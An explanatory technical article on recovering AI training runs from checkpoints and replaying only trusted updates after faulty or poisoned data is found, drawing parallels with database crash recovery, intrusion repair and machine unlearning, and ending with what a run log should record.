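# Restoring an AI Training Pipeline and Replaying Only Trusted Updates

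## Checkpoints, logs and replay in databases and in AI training

An AI training pipeline consists of the data, code, settings and machines used to train a model. Its main output is a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in a long series of small changes, and at intervals developers save a copy of the whole state, called a checkpoint. If some of the data later proves to be faulty, unauthorised or poisoned (planted by an attacker to alter the model's behaviour), developers can return to an earlier checkpoint and reapply only the changes they still trust, a procedure called selective replay. Databases and some business software have long used similar methods, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

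Suppose a bad file entered a training run three weeks ago and the team notices today. Since then, the model has also trained on a lot of good data, and engineers have cleaned up the dataset and corrected a setting or two. Restoring the checkpoint from before the fault removes the file's influence but also discards all of that later work. Continuing from today's weights keeps both the later work and the file's influence.

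Sometimes there is no clean checkpoint to restore. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a case from the training of SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights. The company, which builds and hosts open AI models, planned to train it on 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) using 384 GPUs. The first two days went smoothly, and the loss, the running measure of the model's error, looked fine. But at about 1 trillion tokens, the model was doing worse on benchmark tests than its 1.7-billion-weight predecessor had at the same point. SmolLM3 did not fit on one GPU, so the software split it into two slices, and it mistakenly used the same random seed to generate both slices' starting values when each needed its own. The fault was in the weights before the first step, so every checkpoint contained it, and the team had to restart the run from the beginning.

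Recovery is more promising when a fault enters partway through training, because the team has a clean checkpoint to return to. How much of the later work the team can recover depends on what the checkpoint contains and what the team logged after it.

### One step of training, and what a checkpoint must hold

Training repeats one short cycle, about three million times in the plan for SmolLM3. The program takes a batch, a small portion of the dataset. In the forward pass, the model uses its current weights to compute predictions for that batch. In the backward pass, the program computes the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how much a slight change would raise or lower the loss. The optimizer then uses the gradient to produce new weights and updates the optimizer state, the running averages and counters it needs for the next step. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, numbers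 these states so that each step takes version N of the weights and optimizer state and produces version N+1 of both.

One such change to the weights is an update. A change to the dataset, such as the deletion of a document, is a data change and has a separate history. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, a proposal for deleting people's data from language models by replaying their training from a log, writes the update like this:

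$$\theta_{t+1} = \text{UPDATE}\Big(\theta_t,\ \sum_{i} g(\theta_t;\, B_{t,i},\, S_{t,i}),\ \eta_t,\ \Omega_t\Big)$$

Here θ is the weights and Ω is the optimizer state. The B terms are microbatches, pieces of the batch that the machine processes one after another before making a single update. The S terms are random seeds, g is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, which scales the update. The weights θ appear twice on the right-hand side, once as the values being updated and once as an input to the gradient, so the same batch produces a different update if the weights are different.

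Using a model requires only its weights, but resuming training requires much more saved state. Adam, the usual family of optimizers for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for making checkpoints smaller, resuming without these averages can make the next updates noisy and cause the loss to spike. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats the optimizer state, which includes these averages, as essential for any restart.

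These averages also take up most of the file. *LLMTailor* puts a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model. The 16-bit copy used for computing takes 2 bytes per weight, and a more precise master copy and the two averages take 4 bytes each, for a total of 14. For a model with 8 billion weights, the checkpoint takes 112 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the model alone. Inkawhich (2018), in *Saving and Loading Models*, the official guide for the PyTorch training library, gives a lower figure of two to three times, which would fit a model that holds everything in one precision.

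The rest of a checkpoint is small and easy to forget. The rollback in *SOLAR* (2026), which presents an automatic controller for the learning rate, restores the full list: the weights and optimizer state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the scaling state for mixed-precision arithmetic, the state of the random-number generator on every device, and the position in the data. In a test, the researchers forced the learning rate up to eight times its normal value, then restored the checkpoint and let training continue. The run drew identical samples and matched the reference run to within 3 × 10⁻⁷, though not bit for bit. The rollback does not reset the controller, so the correction it made in response to the failure remains in force. The rollback is therefore selective in a small way, because it keeps one later change and discards the others.

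The same setup is little help with a three-week-old problem. *SOLAR* keeps two checkpoints, 1,000 updates apart, and overwrites the older one each time it saves. This takes only 0.59% of running time for a model with a billion weights and is enough to recover from a sudden failure, but if a fault is more than 2,000 updates old, both checkpoints were saved after it began.

*CropCop* (2026) has a similar list for a model that recognises plant diseases. The model trained on Kaggle, a data-science platform that limits session length, so interruptions were certain. Its checkpoints also include a fingerprint of the configuration, and the program writes them only between updates. The aim was to stop an interrupted session from "silently becoming a different experiment". For example, mixed-precision training sometimes skips an update, as it did ten times in this run, and the program must then leave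 the optimizer-dependent state unchanged. A resumed run that counted batches as updates would have been off by ten steps.

Restoring old files also carries a security risk. PyTorch's default format relies on Python's pickle, and loading a pickle file can run code hidden inside it, as *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) points out. If an intruder may have had access to the storage, the checkpoint needs checking before anyone loads it.

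### Transactions and the write-ahead log

A checkpoint saves a system's state at one moment. To reach a later state without redoing all the work, the system also needs a record of what happened in between. Databases have the most mature form of this record.

Databases group changes into transactions, which take effect either completely or not at all. A transfer between two accounts, for example, must not debit one and fail to credit the other. A transaction becomes final when it commits, and the database then guarantees that its effects will survive a crash. This guarantee takes some engineering because the database works on copies of its pages in memory and writes them to disk later. A crash erases the memory, so the disk may lack changes from committed transactions and may contain changes from uncommitted ones.

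*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) sets out a recovery method for this situation, which IBM built to varying degrees into DB2 and other products. The method depends on a write-ahead log, a file to which the database appends a numbered record of every change. The database must write to the log on disk the information needed to reverse (undo) a change before the changed page overwrites the old one on disk. It must also write to the log on disk the information needed to reapply (redo) all of a transaction's changes before the transaction can finish committing.

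A bank account with three entries shows the method at work. The account starts at 100, and each entry is a transaction of its own. The log, slightly simplified, looks like this:

| Log number | Entry | Old balance | New balance | Committed before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wages: add 10 | 100 | 110 | Yes |
| 2 | Fraudulent withdrawal: subtract 60 | 110 | 50 | Yes |
| 3 | Refund: add 20 | 50 | 70 | No |

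Suppose that when the machine crashed, the page on disk showed a balance of 110 and log number 1, which identifies the last change the page contained. Recovery makes three passes.

1. The analysis pass reads the log from the last database checkpoint to the end. It finds that entry 3 never committed, and it works out where the redoing has to start.
2. The redo pass goes forward. It skips entry 1, because the number on the page shows that the page already includes it. It applies entries 2 and 3, and the balance goes to 50 and then to 70.
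3. The undo pass goes backward and removes entry 3, which brings the balance to 50. It logs this removal as well, so that a second crash in the middle of recovery cannot lead to the same 20 coming off twice.

The database redoes entry 3 before undoing it because recovery first restores the exact state at the crash, including uncommitted work, and only then rolls anything back. Mohan and colleagues call this "repeating history". The database works in this order because some log records, such as "add 5 to field 3", describe an operation without giving the old and new values. It must know whether such an addition has already been applied, since it can safely redo only a missing addition and undo only one that is present. It checks this using the number on each page.

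(The word "checkpoint" differs between the two fields. In ARIES it means a short entry in the log that lists the transactions in progress and the changed pages still waiting for the disk. It contains none of the data. The relative of a training checkpoint is the backup, or image copy.)

The account ends at 50, which is correct under the rules of crash recovery, but the customer is still missing 60. The fraudulent withdrawal had committed, so the redo pass restored it like any other committed entry. Liu and Hao (2002) start from this gap in *Efficient Damage Assessment and Repair in Resilient Distributed Database Systems*, where they look for a way to repair the damage from malicious transactions. Standard recovery never undoes a committed transaction, even though a commit is no evidence that the transaction was desirable. A training run that can recover from crashes has the same limitation.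 If the poisoned batch went in before the last checkpoint, restarting from that checkpoint restores the batch's influence too.

Administrators ordinarily undo a committed mistake by returning the database to an earlier state. The manual of the open-source database PostgreSQL, under *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, describes how to restore a backup, replay the log from there, and stop just before the mistake. In its example, someone drops an important table at 5:15 on Tuesday afternoon and realises it at noon on Wednesday, so the administrator restores the state of 5:14. This recovers the table, but, as in the three-week problem, the restored copy lacks everything the database recorded between Tuesday afternoon and Wednesday noon, including entries that had nothing to do with the table.

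Two other details in the manual matter for training. After such a recovery, PostgreSQL starts a new "timeline", a separately numbered series of log files. The new history therefore does not overwrite the old one, and the administrator can still go back to it. The log does not cover the configuration files, because people edit those by hand, so an administrator who relies on the log alone can recover all the data but end up with the wrong settings.

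### Event sourcing

In the designs above, the log protects the data. In event sourcing, the log is the source of the data, and the software can derive the data from it at any time. Fowler's *Event Sourcing* (2005) describes applications that make every change to their state through an event object and store those events in order for as long as the state exists. Beber's *In Pursuit of Total Reproducibility* (2025) compares this to a bank balance, which is the sum of the account's transactions, and gives the version-control program git as the best-known software example.

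With a complete log, the software can discard the current state and rebuild it by running every event again. It can also stop partway to show the state at an earlier date. If a past event was wrong, it can return to a point before that event, replace it with the correct one and rerun the later events. Rebuilding from the start is slow, so applications also save snapshots. In Fowler's example, a system takes a snapshot overnight, and after a crash during the day it loads that snapshot and replays only the day's events.

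Whether an event can be reversed depends on how the log records it. If entry 1 of the bank account is recorded as "add 10", subtracting 10 reverses it. If it is recorded as "set the balance to 110", reversing it also requires the old balance of 100, which is why the table above has a column for old values. Fowler adds that reversal is a convenience, since restoring a snapshot and running forward always achieves the same result. This takes longer when the snapshot is old.

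Replaying events forward can still produce the wrong state if the software queries outside systems. Suppose an event on 5 December made the software look up an exchange rate. If the software looks the rate up again during a replay on 20 December, it gets a different answer and ends up in a different state. Fowler's remedy is to store the reply to every outside query and reuse it during replay. Running old events through new code can also change the resulting state, which is welcome when the new code fixes a bug and confusing otherwise.

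### Logging results and logging inputs

A log can record either the effect of each change on the state or the inputs to the change, so that the system can carry it out again. This distinction matters a great deal for a trained model but hardly matters for a bank account, because adding 20 has the same effect on any balance.

For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0. Each batch contains one target number, and each update moves the weight halfway towards it. The targets are 10, 4 and 8, so the weight goes to 5, then to 4.5, then to 6.25. A log of results contains the amounts by which the weight changed (+5, −0.5 and +1.75), which are called recorded differences. A log of inputs contains the targets and the rule "go halfway". Replaying either log in full gives 6.25.

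Without the second batch, adding up the remaining differences gives 6.75. Running the remaining inputs again gives 6.5, because the third update now starts from 5 and moves halfway to 8. Training that never included the second batch would also have reached 6.5. The sum is wrong because the recorded +1.75 was correct only for a starting weight of 4.5.

Recorded differences and logs of inputs differ just as much in the storage and computation they need. For a model with 8 billion weights, the recorded difference of one update takes about 16 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, before compression. Abdullah X's log of inputs takes 32 bytes per microbatch and contains no text or gradients. But adding a recorded difference back is a simple sum that needs neither the dataset nor the training code, whereas replaying a log of inputs needs both and repeats the computation of every update it covers. Abdullah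 X uses inputs for the long history and recorded differences for the most recent steps.

Teams have to settle this before training begins. Fowler found it very hard to add replay to software whose builders had not planned for it, and a training run that has finished without a log offers even less to work with. The log in question, the record of the inputs and settings of every update, is the run log. Abdullah X models it openly on the write-ahead log of ARIES, and the other terms pair off in the same way:

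| Role | Database or event-sourced software | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Stored data | Weights and optimizer state |
| Unit of change | Transaction or event | Update |
| Point at which a change becomes part of the history | Commit | The next step starts from the new weights |
| Position in the history | Log number | Step number |
| Record of changes | Write-ahead log or event log | Run log |
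| Record of a result | Old and new values | Recorded difference |
| Record of an input | Event or operation, with stored replies to outside queries | Batch, random seed and learning rate |
| Saved copy of the state | Backup, image copy or snapshot | Checkpoint |
| Applying a change again | Redo | Running the step again, or adding its recorded difference |
| Taking a change back out | Undo | Subtracting the recorded difference |
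| History after a restoration | New timeline | New branch of the run |
| Harmful change that became final | Committed malicious transaction | Untrusted update already in the weights |

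## How databases undo a bad change and keep the good ones, and why weights differ

Point-in-time recovery removes a fraudulent withdrawal along with every later entry. In a bank with thousands of customers, most of those later entries are honest payments in accounts the fraudster never touched. It would be better to remove the one bad transaction and leave the unrelated ones in place. Honest transactions that used a balance the bad one had changed are harder to handle, because their results are now wrong too.

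*Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks* (Jajodia, Ammann and Liu, 2001), a report for the US Air Force, describes how a database can find these transactions and repair only the damaged part. The method was published in a journal in 2002. It requires a record of what each transaction read and wrote, but an ordinary write-ahead log usually records only the writes.

### Tracing damage through reads and writes

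A transaction depends on an earlier one if it reads a value that the earlier one wrote. A dependency graph shows each dependency as an arrow from the earlier transaction to the later one. A good transaction is affected if a chain of arrows of any length leads to it from a bad one.

The software can go through the log once, in order, and keep a list of dirty items, which are values that may be wrong. It adds everything a bad transaction wrote to the list. A good transaction that read a dirty item is affected, so everything it wrote goes on the list too. In the log below, accounts A, B, C and D start at 100, 50, 200 and 40.

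| No. | Transaction | Reads and writes | Result | Dirty accounts afterwards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forged deposit of 60 into A | A | A: 100 → 160 | A | Malicious |
| 2 | Wages of 20 into B | B | B: 50 → 70 | A | Unaffected |
| 3 | Transfer of half of A to C | A, C | A: 160 → 80; C: 200 → 280 | A, C | Affected |
| 4 | Transfer of 30 from B to D | B, D | B: 70 → 40; D: 40 → 70 | A, C | Unaffected |
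| 5 | Interest of 10% on C | C | C: 280 → 308 | A, C | Affected |

Transaction 5 never touched account A, but it paid interest on forged money that transaction 3 had moved to C. Transaction 4 also depends on an earlier transaction, the wage payment, but that payment was legitimate, so the dependency does no harm.

The repair goes backward through the log and restores the old values for transactions 5, 3 and 1. Account C returns to 280 and then to 200, and account A returns to 160 and then to 100. B and D keep their balances of 40 and 70. Restoring the old values cannot damage the two surviving transactions, because neither used a dirty account.

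The two affected transactions are gone, although their owners were authorized to make them. If the bank runs them again on the repaired balances, A ends at 50 and C at 275. The instruction "transfer half of A to C" is still valid, but the original results, 80 and 308, are unusable because the amounts in the log came from a false balance.

Damage spreads only from a write to a later read. If the forger's transaction had also read account B before the wages arrived, the wage deposit would still be unaffected, since it read nothing the forger had written. Jajodia and colleagues also assume that a transaction always reads an item before overwriting it, which simplifies the bookkeeping.

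Tracking what each transaction read takes the most resources. Logging every read allows an exact repair, but takes storage and processing time during normal operation. An alternative that uses fewer resources is to work out the reads afterwards from a transaction's code and inputs. Jajodia and colleagues tried this on TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesale supplier. Its new-order transactions take a warehouse, a district, a customer and a list of items as inputs, which are enough to identify the records they read. For some transactions, the method produces a list that includes every record read but may include others. The repair then still removes all the damage, but may also undo a few good transactions.

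### Saving affected transactions by reordering

The graph method undoes every affected transaction, including those that would have made the same change anyway. For example, if transaction 3 had been a deposit of 10 into account A, the method would undo it because it had read the forged balance, even though it would have added 10 whatever the balance was.

*Rewriting Histories* (Liu, Ammann and Jajodia, 2000) describes a way to keep some of these transactions. Its algorithm rearranges the recorded history so that good transactions come first and bad ones last, without changing the final state, and then cuts off the end. It can move a good transaction ahead of a bad one if the good one read nothing the bad one wrote. Used alone, this rule saves the same transactions as the graph method. The algorithm saves more by also allowing the move when both orders lead to the same result.

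Jajodia and colleagues give an example with one bad transaction and two good ones, here with starting values of u = 30, x = 0, y = 50 and z = 0:

1. Bad: if u is above 10, add 100 to x and subtract 20 from y.
2. Good: subtract 20 from u.
3. Good: add 10 to x and 30 to z.

The history ends with u = 10, x = 110, y = 30 and z = 30. If the bad transaction were simply moved to the end, its condition would fail, because u has fallen to 10 by then. The algorithm therefore attaches a fix, which is the value the transaction originally read, u = 30. With the fix, the reordered history ends in the same state as the original, and the database can remove the bad transaction by subtracting 100 from x and adding 20 to y. This leaves x at 10 and z at 30. The graph method would have undone the third transaction too, returning both x and z to 0.

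Restoring the old value of x from the log would set it to 0 and erase the good addition, so a database that works this way has to run "add 10 to x" again afterwards. Two further rules cover later transactions that cancel or completely override an earlier one. Jajodia and colleagues prove that the extended versions never save fewer transactions than the graph method and sometimes save more.

How many good changes reordering can preserve depends on the arithmetic. Additions give the same total in any order, but the transfer in the table moves half of account A, so its result depends on when it runs. Adding 60 to 100 and then halving leaves 80, while halving first and then adding 60 leaves 110. The only way to keep that transfer is to run it again.

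### Retro: running affected actions again

Retro, a research system for Linux, automates this re-running. In *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010) give the example of an attacker, Eve, who breaks into a server and adds an account for herself to the password file. She also adds a line to a document-conversion script, so that anyone who uses the script restarts her malicious program. Later, the administrator adds an account for Alice, who logs in and converts a document. Restoring a backup from before the attack would remove Eve's account, but it would also remove Alice's account and document.

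During normal operation, Retro takes snapshots of the file system and records what programs do in an action history graph. The graph links actions to the files and processes they read or changed. It also records enough about each action's inputs to run the action again or to check whether those inputs would now be different. After an attack, the administrator identifies the action that started it, and the repair proceeds as follows:

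1. Retro rolls back the files that the bad action changed and replaces the action with one that does nothing (a no-op). For example, it replaces a malicious write with a write of zero bytes.
2. It goes through the later actions that used those files, in their original order. If an action's inputs are the same as before, Retro keeps the recorded result and moves on.
3. If the inputs are different, Retro rolls back what the action touched and runs it again with the corrected inputs. This may change the inputs of still later actions, so the check continues from there.

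The check on inputs avoids most of the repair work. Alice's login read the password file, which Eve had changed, but the login needed only Alice's line. Retro therefore reruns the small function that looks up that line, gets the same answer and does not rerun the rest of the login. In another test, where an attacker had changed the administrator's password, Retro repaired 7 processes, functions and files with the check, compared with 724 without it.

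A trivial difference can still force a repair system to rerun a lot of work. Linux gives every user a number, and with Eve's account gone, the command that created Alice's account would have picked a different number for her, forcing Retro to rerun her whole session. Kim and colleagues prevented this by making Retro try the original number first.

Some effects have already left the machine. If a user would have seen different output on the screen, Retro emails the user the difference, which Kim and colleagues call a compensating action. If a program would have sent different network traffic, the administrator can ignore the difference, send the traffic again or resolve it by hand.

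Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten scenarios: two real attacks they recorded on a decoy server, two they designed to be difficult, and six from earlier research. Retro removed the damage and kept the legitimate work in all ten. By their count, six needed no help from the user, two needed confirmation that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo work by hand. The individual results add up to five, three and two, apparently because the changed-password attack also needed one answer from the user.

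Recording all this slows the computer by 35 to 127% and produces 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day. The low figures are for a website that collects conference papers, and the high ones are for machines that constantly compile software or serve small files. If a spare processor core handles the logging, the slowdown nearly disappears for the website and falls to between 18 and 33% for the heavy workloads.

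The repair can be fast because the time it takes depends mostly on how much the attack affected. A small test repair took 0.3 seconds on its own and only 4.7 seconds when the log was 10,000 times larger.

One of the difficult attacks affected nearly everything, because the attacker had replaced the program that handles remote logins and every later login ran through the malicious version. Retro had to repair 880 objects with or without its check on inputs. It also required the administrator to redo each login session by hand, which Kim and colleagues concede would not be practical on a real system, so Retro relies on administrators noticing such wide-reaching attacks early. Model training has the same problem after a bad update, because all later training depends on the changed weights.

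### Every later update reads the changed weights

In the graph test, an ordinary training update reads and writes the entire state, because each step starts from the current weights and optimizer state and replaces both. An untrusted update therefore makes the entire state dirty, and every later update in the run reads a dirty state and writes a new one. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this dependence on earlier updates among the main reasons why removing data from a trained model is hard.

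The dependency graph of a training run is thus a single chain. If update 1,000 of 10,000 proves to be bad, the first 999 are unaffected and the last 9,000 are all affected. The bank could keep transactions 2 and 4 because they used other accounts, but in ordinary training each update starts from the weights the previous one produced.

Retro's check on inputs does not help either. It could keep the recorded result of a later update only if the corrected run reached exactly the same weights and optimizer state that the original run had at that point. The optimizer state matters because, as Abdullah X points out, two models with equal weights but different running averages can still diverge in later training.

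The graph shows only that a dependence exists, and some dependences might be too small to matter. Experiments suggest that the effect of a small disturbance depends heavily on its timing. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made extremely small changes to one of two otherwise identical training runs. Early changes reliably made the runs diverge, but the effect weakened rapidly as training continued. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), an early change of only 10⁻⁷ could later produce a substantial loss barrier between the two models, meaning that the error rises and then falls along a straight line between their weights. Such a barrier is a sign that training has found two separate solutions.

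These experiments disturbed the runs directly instead of removing a batch, but removing a batch also changes the weights slightly. A fault in the first days of training can therefore lead to a different model, and the results recorded after it are a poor guide to what a clean run would have produced. After a late fault, the clean run may end up much closer to the original, but it still will not match exactly, so a team that keeps the later results as recorded is accepting an approximation.

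Even replacing the bad update with a no-op takes some care, because AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer, changes the state even when the gradient is zero. It advances its step counter, shrinks its running averages and applies weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero. If a deletion leaves an update with no data, Abdullah X's system skips the optimizer step during replay and keeps only the update's place in the sequence. Running the step with a zero gradient is also legitimate but produces a different model, so a team has to decide in advance which one it means by "without the bad update".

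### A worked example with one weight

The earlier one-weight model, with a bad example added, shows how a bad update spoils the later results. The weight w again starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each target a:

$$w := w + 0.5\,(a - w)$$

The run trains on a good example with a = 4, a bad one with a = 20 and another good one with a = 8.

| Example | Original run | Clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Good, a = 4 | 0 → 2 (change of +2) | 0 → 2 (change of +2) |
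| Bad, a = 20 | 2 → 11 (change of +9) | Left out |
| Good, a = 8 | 11 → 9.5 (change of −1.5) | 2 → 5 (change of +3) |

The last example is the same in both runs, and there is nothing wrong with it. But it lowered the weight from 11 to 9.5 in the original run, and it raises the weight from 2 to 5 in the clean run. The recorded change of −1.5 is therefore not worth keeping, even though the example is.

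Subtracting the bad step's recorded difference of 9 from the final weight gives 0.5. The clean result is 5, so the weight has gone from 4.5 too high to 4.5 too low, and the error is as large as before.

The same thing happens with any numbers. Suppose that just after the bad step, the clean run's weight is w and the original run's weight is w + d. The next good example, with target a, changes them by

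$$0.5\,(a - w) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5\,(a - w - d)$$

respectively. The recorded change is therefore off by d/2, and the gap between the two weights shrinks from d to d/2. Each further step halves the gap again without ever closing it, at least in exact arithmetic. As long as any gap remains, every recorded change is wrong for the clean run.

Subtraction therefore gets worse as a fault gets older. By the end of the example, only 4.5 of the original 9 is still in the weight, so subtracting 9 removes twice as much as it should. After another good example with a = 8, the original run would be at 8.75 and the clean run at 6.5. Doing nothing would then leave an error of 2.25, while subtracting 9 would leave an error of 6.75.

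Reordering fails here as well. If the bad example is moved to the end, the weight goes from 2 to 5 and then ends at 12.5 instead of 9.5. Two of these updates give the same result in either order only if their targets are equal. The bank deposits could be reordered because each added a fixed amount, but the size of a training step depends on the current weight.

Real training takes much smaller steps, so subtraction is more accurate soon after a bad update. If each update moved the weight only a thousandth of the way to its target, 99% of the bad update's effect would remain after 10 further updates, and subtracting the recorded difference would be nearly right. After 3,000 updates, only about 5% would remain, and nearly all of the subtraction would be a new error. In a network with many weights, errors also spread between weights, so no single percentage describes the remaining effect. Approximate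 replay methods try to estimate that effect.

In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) offer a practical way to remove data from image classifiers by subtracting the updates from the batches that contained it. They acknowledge that the result differs from a model that never trained on those batches. In their tests, accuracy stayed close to the original when they removed 1% of the batches or fewer, and fell quickly beyond that. A little further training restored it. A model can therefore remain useful after small subtractions, but its accuracy doesn't show whether its weights are close to those of a clean run.

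### When later updates can be kept

Updates form a single chain because they all change the same set of weights, but some training pipelines keep their weights separate. Developers often adapt a large model by freezing it (leaving its weights unchanged) and training a small set of additional weights called an adapter. If they train two adapters separately on the same frozen model and the data for one proves to be poisoned, the other is unaffected. Bourtoule and colleagues use this kind of separation to confine damage in advance, training several models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions. Abdullah X lists newer designs that do the same with adapters and prompts.

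Freezing the weights does not make them clean. A frozen model no longer changes, but every adapter trained on top of it still reads its weights in the forward pass. If the bad update came before the freeze, all the adapters are affected, even though none of them ever writes to the main model. The test is the same as for bank accounts:

| Bad update changed | Later update trains | Does it read the changed weights? | Can its result stay? |
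|---|---|---|---|
| The shared weights of a model | The same weights | Yes | No |
| The main model, before the freeze | An adapter on that model | Yes | No |
| Adapter 1 | Adapter 2, with adapter 1 switched off | No | Yes |
| A model trained on one part of the data | A separate model trained on another part | No | Yes |

The separation has to be complete. If developers merge adapter 1 into the main model, it affects everything they later train on that model. Even two adapters that share no weights can influence each other if they train in the same step. Many training programs limit the overall size of the gradient, so an extreme batch for one adapter can shrink the other's update.

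Another exception is a model that can be computed from a few sums over its data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) traces this idea to Cao and Yang, who introduced the term machine unlearning. Suppose the model is a single number, the average of its examples. For 4, 20 and 8, the software stores a sum of 32 and a count of 3. To remove the 20, it changes these to 12 and 2, and the new average is 6, the same as if it had used only the good examples. The software can remove each contribution separately because no example influenced how it handled the next one.

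Cao and Yang's method works best when the algorithm fixes in advance what it will compute from the data. In neural network training, each gradient depends on the weights produced by all earlier batches. Bourtoule and colleagues note that, because of this dependence, the corrected model is no longer guaranteed to converge under methods like Cao and Yang's. They also note that there is no efficient way to rewrite deep network training as fixed sums.

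## What to record while training runs

A bad update affects almost all the training that follows, so a team that wants to keep that training has to rerun it from its inputs. The run log must therefore contain every input that influenced an update. These include the order of the examples, how they were grouped and the random numbers the program drew, because the same dataset leads to different weights if any of these changes.

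### The 32-byte record

Abdullah X's system draws up a plan before training begins. For every microbatch, the plan fixes the identifiers of its examples in order, a random seed, a learning rate, the number of the update it contributes to, and whether it is the last microbatch before the optimizer changes the weights. During the run, the program writes the same information to the log in records of exactly 32 bytes:

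| Field | Bytes | Use in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier tag | 8 | Checks that the separate list of examples matches this record |
| Random seed | 8 | Reproduces the random draws |
| Learning rate | 4 | Gives the value to apply |
| Step number | 4 | Shows which update the microbatch belongs to |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Checks the size of the microbatch |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the end of an update |
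| Checksum (CRC32) | 4 | Detects damage to the record |

The identifiers vary in number and length, so they go in a separate file, the manifest, along with a longer fingerprint of each list. The 8-byte tag links each record to its manifest entry. It can catch an accidental mix-up but is too short to protect against deliberate forgery.

Abdullah X's program resets its random-number generators with a new seed before each microbatch, so leaving out an example from update 200 doesn't change the random draws at update 5,000. Many programs instead set one seed at the start, which makes the random numbers at update 5,000 depend on how many draws all the earlier updates made.

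The recorded learning rate is the value the optimizer used, not the formula that produced it. The formula often depends on the planned length of the run, so a replay that skipped some updates and recalculated the schedule could apply different learning rates to the updates it kept.

The step number and the flags show how microbatches combine into updates. In Abdullah X's largest test, on a model with 2.8 billion weights, each microbatch contained one example, and 16 microbatches made one update. The program adds up their gradients, and the flag on the sixteenth marks when the optimizer uses the total. The run had 20,256 microbatches and 1,266 updates.

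Its records took 648,192 bytes and its manifest 3,453,690, or 4.1 megabytes in total. The manifest used about 170 bytes per example. In a smaller run with four examples per microbatch, it used only 56, presumably because each manifest entry has a fixed overhead. A compact binary list could use 8 bytes per example.

Abdullah X compares the 4.1 megabytes with an 11.1-gigabyte checkpoint, a ratio of 0.037%. The checkpoint's size equals 4 bytes per weight, which leaves no room for Adam's two running averages, apparently because it was saved before the first update. A checkpoint saved mid-run would be about three times as large if the averages used the same precision, so the ratio would be even smaller.

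But the ratio does not apply to a full pretraining run, because the log grows with the amount of data and the checkpoint grows with the size of the model. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail for an estimate. Laguna XS.2, a coding model with 33.4 billion weights, trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens and updates of 24 million tokens. That makes about 1.25 million updates and 7.3 billion sequences. The identifiers would take 59 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. If every sequence were its own microbatch, the 32-byte records would add 234 gigabytes.

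The log would then be slightly larger than one checkpoint, which takes about 267 gigabytes. The checkpoint holds a master copy of the weights and the single running average that XS.2's optimizer, Muon, keeps for most of them, both in 32-bit numbers. With eight sequences to a microbatch, the log would shrink to 88 gigabytes. Storing a log of either size is practical for a run on 2,048 GPUs.

A training sequence often contains pieces of several documents, so its identifier is useful only with a table that maps it to those documents. Poolside keeps these kinds of records and can trace a token in a finished training file through filtering, deduplication and rewriting to its source document.

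The manifest also needs protection. If its identifiers contain names or account numbers, the manifest remains personal data even after the team has deleted the examples. Abdullah X suggests keyed pseudonyms, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can connect to a person.

### What the record leaves out

Thirty-two bytes are enough to repeat an update only if the code, libraries and hardware stay the same. Abdullah X's program records these separately for each run. It also replaces readable model names with the 40-character codes of exact versions, because a name can point to different files a year later. The program refuses to start if any of these details has changed.

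A production run goes through many such environments. Teams also change its data and settings while it is under way, so the log needs several other kinds of record:

| Record | Contents | When to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Code version, libraries and drivers, GPU types and machine names, division of the work among machines, checkpoint loaded | At every start and restart |
| Outcome | Whether the optimizer applied or skipped the update, the loss, the size of the gradient | At every update |
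| Data mixture | Old and new share of each source, version of each source | At every change |
| Grading | Version and settings of the reward function or grader, and the scores it gave | Settings at every change, scores with every rollout |
| Intervention | What someone changed by hand, the reason, the first step affected | Before training continues |
| Approval | The person, program or check that allowed a change, and the evidence it used | Before the change takes effect |

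The outcome record is necessary because a plan written in advance cannot predict which updates mixed-precision training will skip.

The team needs to record the data mixture separately, even though the manifest already lists every example. Poolside's data service combines sources according to set weights and a curriculum. If a source is found to be poisoned, the manifest shows which of its examples the model saw. To replace them with good data, the team also needs to know the source's intended share of the mixture.

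The grading record applies to reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers or sequences of actions, called rollouts. A reward function or a grader, which is often another model, scores each rollout. An outside grader may give the same rollout a different score next month, just as Fowler's exchange rate may change, so the log has to keep both the rollouts and their scores.

Interventions can easily go unrecorded because they tend to happen during emergencies. Poolside once found a machine that produced wrong arithmetic, removed it and let the run continue through a short correction period. It had also taken part in earlier runs, with only subtle symptoms. If session records include machine names, a team can list every run and update that a faulty machine contributed to.

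Without the approval record, nobody can tell later whether an update was trusted. At Poolside, every configuration is code in a single repository and every run has a unique identifier, so most of the information is in one place. AI agents there also design and launch experiments and debug runs. An approval record for an agent's change should name the agent and the person or rule that authorized it.

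If a run saves a checkpoint at step 5,000 and crashes at step 5,400, the program reloads the checkpoint and trains through steps 5,001 to 5,400 again. The log then contains two sets of records for those steps, but only the second describes updates that led to the final weights. The 32-byte record has no field to tell them apart. Adding a branch number, like PostgreSQL's timeline, solves this. Restarts are common at scale. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (Borrill, 2026) cites 419 interruptions in 54 days for Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or nearly eight a day.

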